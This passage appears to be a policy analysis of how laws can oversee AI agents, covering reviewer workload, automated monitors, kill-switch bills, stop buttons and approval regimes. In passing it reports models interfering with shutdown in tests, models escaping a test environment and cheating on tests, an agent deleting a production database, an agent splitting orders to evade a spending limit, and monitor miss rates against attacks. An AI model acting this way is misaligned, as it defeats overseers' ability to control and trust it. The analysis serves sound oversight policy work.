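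That reading is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance about safety. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at catching silent defects. Programming skill did help: advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, though the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

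The February data also include Anthropic's other business customers, whose software calls its models directly. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any later review in customers' own systems. If the pattern is real, people supervise agents less closely on complex tasks, where the work is harder to check.

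### 1,000 actions and one reviewer

In an illustrative case, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them wrong, and one reviewer has 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, to check them. She can spend 10 seconds on every action and catch 14% of the errors, or spend over eight minutes on each of 20 actions and catch 90% of the errors among those 20. The 14% comes from Anthropic's test, and the other figures are hypothetical.

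| Method | Errors among the actions she checks | Errors she catches per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, quickly | 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 chosen at random, carefully | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 20 flagged by a monitor that finds 6 of the 10 errors, carefully | 6 | 5.4 |

Careful review of a random sample of 20 actions a day stops very few errors, and on about four days in five the sample contains none. But the review gives a good estimate of the agent's error rate. After 50 days, the reviewer has examined 1,000 actions and found about nine errors, close to the true rate of 1%. The quick reviewer finds 1.4 errors per 1,000 actions, which makes the error rate look seven times lower than it is.

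Careful review of the 20 actions stops more errors than quick review only if those actions contain errors more than about eight times as often as a random sample would. Severity also matters. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer could check them all carefully in just over an hour. An agent that mostly makes payments would take many more irreversible actions. About half of the actions in Anthropic's data were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy.

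AESIA's advice that a person should validate every action is therefore reasonable for a doctor who sets a few insulin doses a day, but poor for an agent that takes 1,000 actions, unless the deployer hires many more reviewers. Four alternatives could improve on it, and a legislature could write each into law.

### Approving plans and exceptions

A person can approve an agent's plan and then review only departures from it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. People evidently engage more with plans, though many of these rejections may come from users changing their minds about the project rather than noticing a danger.

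*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser, with 48 participants. When participants supervised through plans, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but participants were not correspondingly better at intervening once a problematic action became visible.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to accept a high approval rate as proof of safety.

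A statute could require the agent to list its intended external actions before it starts, including payments, messages and deletions. If it later tries to take a hard-to-undo action that is not on the list, software outside the model would block the action until a person approves it. An authority could test this by putting an obstacle in the middle of a task. For example, it could make the planned hotel unavailable and check whether the agent asks before booking a more expensive one.

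### Reviewers with time and authority

Article 26 already requires competence, training and authority, so the main addition would be time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so this does not prove that a slower review would catch more. Still, the manager who approved 40 dismissals in ten minutes probably had too little time to find the broken scanner.

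The law could limit how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and require regular breaks. European road transport law similarly requires lorry drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. A single limit for all AI systems would be arbitrary, since an insulin dose and a job application take different amounts of time to check. Providers could propose a limit for each product, supported by a trial with realistic errors, and deployers would have to keep to it.

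Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the output, and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If these became legal duties, an employer could not pay a recruiter per application processed or penalise her for overriding the agent in good faith. The duties would cost little to impose, and an inspector could check compliance from employment contracts and bonus schemes. The employer would still have to pay for the extra hours of review, which may use up much of what it hoped to save with the agent.

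### Planted errors

An employer can measure a reviewer's vigilance by inserting known mistakes into the material she reviews. Airport security already does this by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" mode to counter automation bias, but only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could cause a real one. Anthropic's experiment avoided this danger by changing only the text the tester saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. Live testing is worth the extra engineering because people who know they are in a training exercise are likely to pay more attention than usual.

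Planted errors would have to be fairly frequent. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and at one planted error a month, even that rough estimate would take 20 months. Frequent planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In the coding study, participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and a visible failure is not quite the same as a planted error.

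A legal duty could require deployers to plant errors of realistic difficulty, record the share that reviewers catch, and give the agent less freedom when that share falls below a threshold. The last requirement is essential because a deployer could otherwise record a failing score every month and change nothing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could reuse to judge performance. Reviewers may also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The law should therefore restrict the use of individual reviewers' results, and someone other than the deployer should update the planted errors.

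### Automated monitors that call in a person

The monitor in the table, which picks out suspicious actions for careful review, resembles products already in use. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the software that coordinates agents requests human review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Claude Code has an automated check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

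In Anthropic's test, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total to just 943, in exchange for all those interruptions. Anthropic made the check the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced it would be the default in most of its Claude apps. A law requiring a person to approve every action would forbid that default and, on these figures, make users less safe.

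The figures come from the company that sells the product. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation. He notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he doubts any version could stop an attack in which ordinary-looking installation instructions lead the agent to a malicious software package. In a separate exercise by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

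An automated monitor alone is unlikely to satisfy Article 14, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system. A monitor could satisfy it as part of an arrangement that brings in a person when needed. A statute could require the provider to run a monitor separate from the agent, hold any flagged action until a named person responds, and let an outside body test the monitor with attacks the provider has not seen. The provider would also have to report both missed errors and false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the 990 correct actions in the example, the reviewer would receive 99 false alarms a day and would probably soon spend only ten seconds approving each one.

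## Duties to be able to stop a system

When a reviewer or an automated monitor finds that an agent is doing damage, someone must be able to stop the agent. A shutdown duty requires a company to maintain that ability and may also let a public authority order the company to use it.

### What it takes to stop an agent

Suppose a faulty update makes the travel agent book the wrong dates. The provider can stop inference, so the model produces no more output and the agent can't make new decisions. But a payment the agent has already sent will still go through. If the agent wrote a program that checks fares every hour and buys when the price drops, it will keep running without the model. The provider therefore also has to withdraw the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach other services), cancel any queued actions, and find every sub-agent and program the agent started.

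Being able to stop only part of a service also helps. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers a company that operates a system meeting the $100 million computing threshold, or a product built on such a system, and offers it to others as a hosted service or in a similar way. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*,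 Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says few companies will reach that revenue figure. She reads the bill as aimed at model developers and the first companies to build on their models, not at ordinary business customers. Some of those customers already ask for similar controls in their contracts with AI vendors.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

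- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. In an opinion piece, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), the sponsor describes the response as "graduated by design", with shutdown as a last resort. However, the bill's text would allow the Secretary to decide against graduated measures after considering them, and would require only that an emergency order be proportionate to the incident.

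The Secretary could issue such an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred" and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, notify users where practicable, and preserve the system's operating records and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and the petition would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The rule that a petition does not suspend an order mentions only petitions to the Secretary, so the court could presumably still suspend the order.

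The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be about 14 times its daily earnings from the system. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from its system, or about $55 million a day, might lose less money by paying the penalty than by complying. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

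One clause could undermine the duty to maintain the controls. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a bug disabled the stop control in an emergency, the company could apparently avoid any penalty by fixing it the following week. Regular tests would find such a bug earlier, but the bill itself does not require them, and it provides for audits only after an order.

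In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, the bill lapses and he would have to reintroduce it, though he would then be in the leadership of a House his party controls.

### Which incidents would count

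The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment, by the system, of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

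All four exclude red-teaming and other structured testing. Without that exclusion, the Hugging Face break-in would fit the definition of loss of control fairly well. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's flaws) as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI describes the break-in as part of an internal evaluation, so the exclusion probably applies. The bill might also not cover the prototype involved, because it was not on offer to anyone.

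Rep. Ted Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as addressing the problems this incident caused. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed break-ins that also happened during testing, so the exclusion may leave out the best-documented kind of case. Some exclusion is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and having to report all of it would discourage testing. It would be enough to exclude conduct that stays inside the test environment or affects only systems whose owners agreed to take part.

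The sponsors also cite the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The researchers had discovered a weakness, but it is hard to identify a covered incident that had occurred. Lieu describes the emergency power as applying to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text would require the Secretary to wait for an incident.

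The definition is also too broad. It sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control, so a shopping agent that splits a toner order to get around a spending limit might qualify. If companies reported every such case, the department could easily overlook the serious ones.

If the $500 million revenue threshold must be met by a single model, the duty could not apply to a model released in March until the following January, because the model has no revenue from the previous year. Companies often replace their best model within a year, so the newest and most capable models could regularly be exempt. Counting a company's revenue from all its large AI systems would solve this.

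### Models that anyone can download

Lieu told CNBC in an interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, change and run (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out including them later. He called them "a difficult problem" because the developer cannot fix copies that other people have altered.

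The bill's text seems to go slightly further than he suggests. A company that only publishes weights is outside the bill, but one that also runs the model as a paid online service could be covered if it meets both thresholds, and so could a cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model. Either could shut down its own service but not a copy on a customer's server, and users who lost the hosted version might download the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has full control only until release, so a shutdown duty cannot replace a check before release.

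### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider has to make this possible, and the deployer's staff decide when to use it, without having to wait for a catastrophe or ask a minister. For example, an employer could stop its recruitment agent because it had begun rejecting everyone over 50.

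The American bill covers a few very large systems, whatever people use them for. Whether Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies depends on how a system is used, even if the model is small. The travel agent is not high-risk, so it would not need a stop button. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can separately demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The phrase "safe state" is the most valuable part of the European rule, and the American bill has no equivalent. However, the AI Act does not define it, so for each kind of product a technical standard would have to define the phrase and set how long a system may take to stop.

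### The proposed British power over data centres

In Britain, some members of Parliament have proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs, in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations to create this power. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

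The amendment handles emergency preparation and accountability better than the American bill. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, whereas the American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. The High Court could cancel certain enforcement measures or order compensation. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

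A power over data centres can also apply to an open-weight model, because it does not depend on the developer's cooperation. But it cannot stop a system that serves British users from a data centre in Virginia, and closing a whole data centre would cut off customers who do not use the faulty system. The amendment also covers less than its supporters suggest. It applies only to systems already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so an unreleased system would not qualify. Yet Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, which backs the amendment, said it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

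The government had not endorsed the proposal when Computer Weekly reported on it. The House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

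In October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Neither account mentions a shutdown power, so ministers appear to have preferred inspection and testing.

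### Kill functions in financial trading

Financial regulators have more experience with kill switches. Since January 2018, an EU regulation has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at any time to contact someone who has it.

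A 2012 fault at the US trading firm Knight Capital shows why these details matter. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, incoming orders activated old, unused code on that server. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders into the market and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

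Knight needed a way to stop sending new orders. A button that cancelled unexecuted orders would not have saved it alone, because millions of its orders had already become trades. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could block an order. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to diagnose the fault while trading continued. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the fault spread to those as well.

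Stopping a trading system is easier than stopping most AI agents, because an exchange can identify every order and has a standard command for cancelling it. An agent may work across 30 websites that have neither. The trading precedent is therefore more useful for payments than for emails or changes to files. But any company could have Knight's main problem, which was the time people took to understand the fault and decide what to do.

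Suppose the faulty travel agent makes 200 wrong bookings a minute across all its customers. An alert sounds after 5 minutes, the staff take 20 minutes to decide whether to stop it, and the stop takes effect a minute later. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Minutes until bookings stop | Wrong bookings |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 26 | 5,200 |
| The stop works almost instantly | 25 | 5,000 |
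| The engineer on duty decides alone, in 5 minutes | 11 | 2,200 |
| Software pauses bookings when the alert sounds | 5 | 1,000 |

A faster stop button barely helps, so a law that requires only the technical ability to stop a system would miss most of the possible gain. That gain comes from giving someone on duty clear authority to act and from letting software pause the system without waiting for anyone. Automatic pauses will sometimes be false alarms, but pausing hotel room sales for ten minutes does much less harm than making 4,000 wrong bookings.

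### What stopping cannot do

Even with the automatic pause, 1,000 customers have the wrong dates. Lieu gives a worse example, in which an agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026. Stopping the agent afterwards would not have helped. A company can recover from a deletion by rolling back (restoring an earlier copy), but only if the agent had no access to that copy. Rolling back also erases any legitimate work done since the copy was made, and it does not retrieve a sent email or payment.

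A provider can sometimes delay an irreversible action so that there is time to cancel it. If outgoing emails wait ten minutes, stopping the system within that time can cancel them. A delay is a good default for deletions and for large payments to strangers. It works less well for booking a cheap fare that may disappear during the delay.

Stopping a system immediately is sometimes unsafe. A car that switches off its steering at 110 km/h is more dangerous than one with a slightly faulty lane-keeping system. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping therefore requires the car to prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a controlled stop, generally after waiting at least ten seconds. An insulin pump could similarly fall back to a fixed rate set by a doctor. For the travel agent, a safe state might mean finishing a journey it has half booked but starting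 no new ones. Providers should have to specify a safe state for each stage of a task and test that the system reaches it.

Stopping a system may also harm the organisations that rely on it. If a hospital relies on an agent to schedule its operating theatres, a shutdown order at 8 a.m. could delay surgery that day. The American bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But falling back on an earlier version of the model may not help, because it may have the same fault, and a backup is of little use if nobody remembers how to run it. Deployers in essential services should therefore practise working without the system, as the British amendment would have data centres practise shutting down.

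Legislators and engineers can't list every failure in advance. Knight Capital had not planned for old code to run again, and a rule that names particular triggers will miss others. Limits on what an agent does are more robust because they work whatever the cause. A cap on bookings per minute or files deleted per hour would apply whether the excess came from a bug, a hostile web page or a badly worded instruction. A single disastrous action could still fall within the cap, so delays and approvals are still necessary for such actions.

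Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. A provider can, for example, give the agent credentials that expire every ten minutes unless a separate system renews them. Once renewal stops, the agent loses access to accounts and payments within ten minutes, even if a stop command fails to arrive or the agent ignores it. But a failure of the renewal system would cut off every agent that relies on it, including those in the middle of important tasks, so the provider would need to plan a safe state for that failure as well.

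## Approval before sale and outright bans

Spending caps, human oversight and shutdown capability apply to a system already in use. A legislature can also act earlier and forbid a company from selling a system, or letting it run unsupervised, until an authority approves it. A ban is stricter because the company cannot get approval at all. Road vehicles have the most developed approval rules for machines that act alone.

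### Levels and operating conditions

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of automation by who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person |
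| 2 | The system steers and sets the speed while the person watches the road | The person |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions | The person, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a typical driver could drive | The system |

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, which can include the type of road, the weather, the light and the area. An automation level means little unless these conditions are also given. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 car that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build.

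Under SAE International's standard for driving automation, a manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE accepts that no complete set of tests could confirm the choice. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car still counts under the standard as the person ready to take over. The standard imposes no requirements of its own. Because manufacturers assign the level themselves, a law that simply let "level 4" cars drive themselves would allow manufacturers to approve their own products.

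### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of the levels. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car may pass for motorways and fail for city streets.

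The authorisation must specify where and when each feature may drive, how it is switched on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take control. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and is listed in a public register. If a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

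The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, fails a requirement or no longer passes the test in every place it is authorised to drive. If the secretary only suspects one of these problems, they can suspend the authorisation temporarily during an inquiry. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let the US government act only after a covered incident had occurred.

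Suppose a driver switches on an authorised self-driving feature on a motorway and the car does 70 mph through roadworks with a 50 mph limit. The driver does not commit the speeding offence, because the UK Parliament has made the "user-in-charge" immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The regulator can impose sanctions on the company instead. The driver is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and tolls.

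As the car nears its exit, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that she must take control within a set period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. If she ignores the demand, she loses her immunity when the period ends, except for anything that happens because the car failed to deal safely with her not responding. She also loses it if she tampered with the car to make the feature run outside its authorised area. In court she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, which will be difficult without the car's records.

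The Act bans driverless use of a vehicle unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. Breaking the ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### Progress so far in Britain

The UK transport secretary has not yet authorised any car as an automated vehicle, and cannot do so until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The law firm CMS expects the authorisation regime to start in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

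A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve did not use the scheme when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. They licensed their cars under the older private hire vehicle rules, which require a licensed driver to sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible. By then, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

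The national government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that Transport for London had not said when it would publish its criteria. The committee had heard about hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres, and it found no convincing plan for helping a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted in a car with no driver. Software agents could have the same problem, because an approval based only on how well a system does its main task can miss everything else that the person it replaces used to do.

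### How much proof to require

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes that self-driving vehicles be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Ten draft principles describe the expected behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services.

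One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in the government's research workshops suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. The government declined, mainly because small pilots cannot produce enough data. A rough calculation supports this. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one death per 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than that, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to cover that distance.

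Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. The UK government cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. That is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates but little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would on average have had less than one fatal crash over that distance. The London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that results from American cities will apply to London's roads.

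The government argues that requiring more than careful and competent driving would delay deployment and its safety benefits. If self-driving cars did 1% of Britain's driving at half the usual death rate, a year's delay would mean about eight more deaths.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of their safety management, record safety data and monitor performance after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the main steps as tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe.

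The forum added the same rules to two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition, so a manufacturer would still need to meet each country's requirements separately.

### What carries over to software agents

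The most useful idea to borrow is approving one feature under stated conditions. An authority could authorise the travel agent's payment feature to buy train and plane tickets from listed sellers for up to €600 a trip, though it could not sensibly certify a general assistant as safe. Searching for flights would need no approval. For a purchase outside these conditions, the agent would have to ask its owner, give her a reasonable time to answer, and safely abandon the purchase if she did not reply.

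The British division of responsibility would also suit agents. The provider would be responsible for the agent's actions, such as booking the wrong date, while the agent was using an authorised feature within its conditions. The owner would remain responsible for her instructions and for any limits she had disabled. This is fairer than holding her responsible for a system sold mainly on the basis that she does not have to watch it.

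Other parts of the vehicle regime depend on features of driving that most software tasks lack. Roads change slowly, and examiners have decades of experience in recognising competent driving. A general assistant may sort job applications and negotiate a lease, using websites that change overnight and sometimes contain text written to mislead it. It is hard to define a careful and competent human benchmark for such varied work. Approval therefore makes most sense for functions, such as payments, that have a recognised human standard and a manageable list of serious errors.

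Testing an agent is much cheaper than testing a car. A tester can have an agent make 300 bookings on simulated websites in an afternoon, and if none goes wrong, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar bookings is below about 1%. But the result applies only to the version she tested, and providers may update a model every few weeks. The result is also unreliable if the agent can cheat on the test, as OpenAI's models did in the July break-in.

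### Medical agents as products or practitioners

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices as products, while the states license doctors. An AI agent that diagnoses patients or prescribes drugs could come under either body of law. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, argued in 2026 that medical agents should be regulated as products.

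There is a good case for product law, which requires a company to support a stated use with evidence and allows the regulator to order a recall. Both matter because a flaw in a model can affect patients in every clinic that uses it, whereas an incompetent doctor harms only her own patients. It also places the duties on a company that can fix every copy of the model.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license AI instead of clearing it as a medical device. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, but most do one narrow task. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that newer systems fit this process less well because they have a much broader range of skills and may involve several companies. One company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and a third supply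 plug-ins, and it is unclear which of them the regulator should hold accountable.

An example from Penn LDI shows how a licence might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at or above the human median on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It would get a licence only after that period, and only for a defined scope, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

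The exam is the weakest part of this plan. Language models have passed medical exams for years, and a high score does not show that a system will detect when a real patient leaves out an important symptom. The supervised period is far more informative, though 300 cases without a serious error would still be consistent with a serious error rate of nearly 1%. Licensing also works on doctors partly because they fear losing their livelihood. Software cannot be deterred this way, so any penalty has to fall on the company, as it would under product law.

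Frequent updates are a problem for both product approval and licensing, because the model can change after it is approved or passes the exam. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) points out that a self-updating system may behave quite differently within months of being cleared. Since 2022, US manufacturers have been able to get advance approval for a plan of specified changes, which partly addresses the problem for product approval. The best arrangement is probably product approval with a licence's supervised period, limited scope and expiry date.

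The choice also determines whether the states or the FDA decide. Utah has gone ahead with a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic prescribes medicines. According to Penn LDI, Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which is for the states to regulate, and the FDA has stayed silent. A bill in Congress would expressly allow AI to prescribe with state approval, which suggests that current law is at best unsettled.

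State licensing need not be strict. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a template for state legislatures, would create a board to license autonomous medical AI. The board would need a two-thirds vote to adopt any rule that restricted what the AI may do or limited market entry. The template presents this requirement as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. That risk is real, but the requirement would also let a minority of the board block a restriction after patients had been harmed.

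### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

No US statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits.

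On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology to foreigners, to two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The government partly reversed course on 26 June by allowing Mythos 5 back for a restricted group of users, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

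The White House and Anthropic disagree about how this happened. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the White House called the order a last resort after Amazon had raised concerns. Anthropic said it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's argument that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way round the model's safeguards) should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

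*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The executive order disclaims licensing, but the government has shown that it can force a model off the market without warning. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to get the government's agreement before launching anything. The Center for American Progress also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

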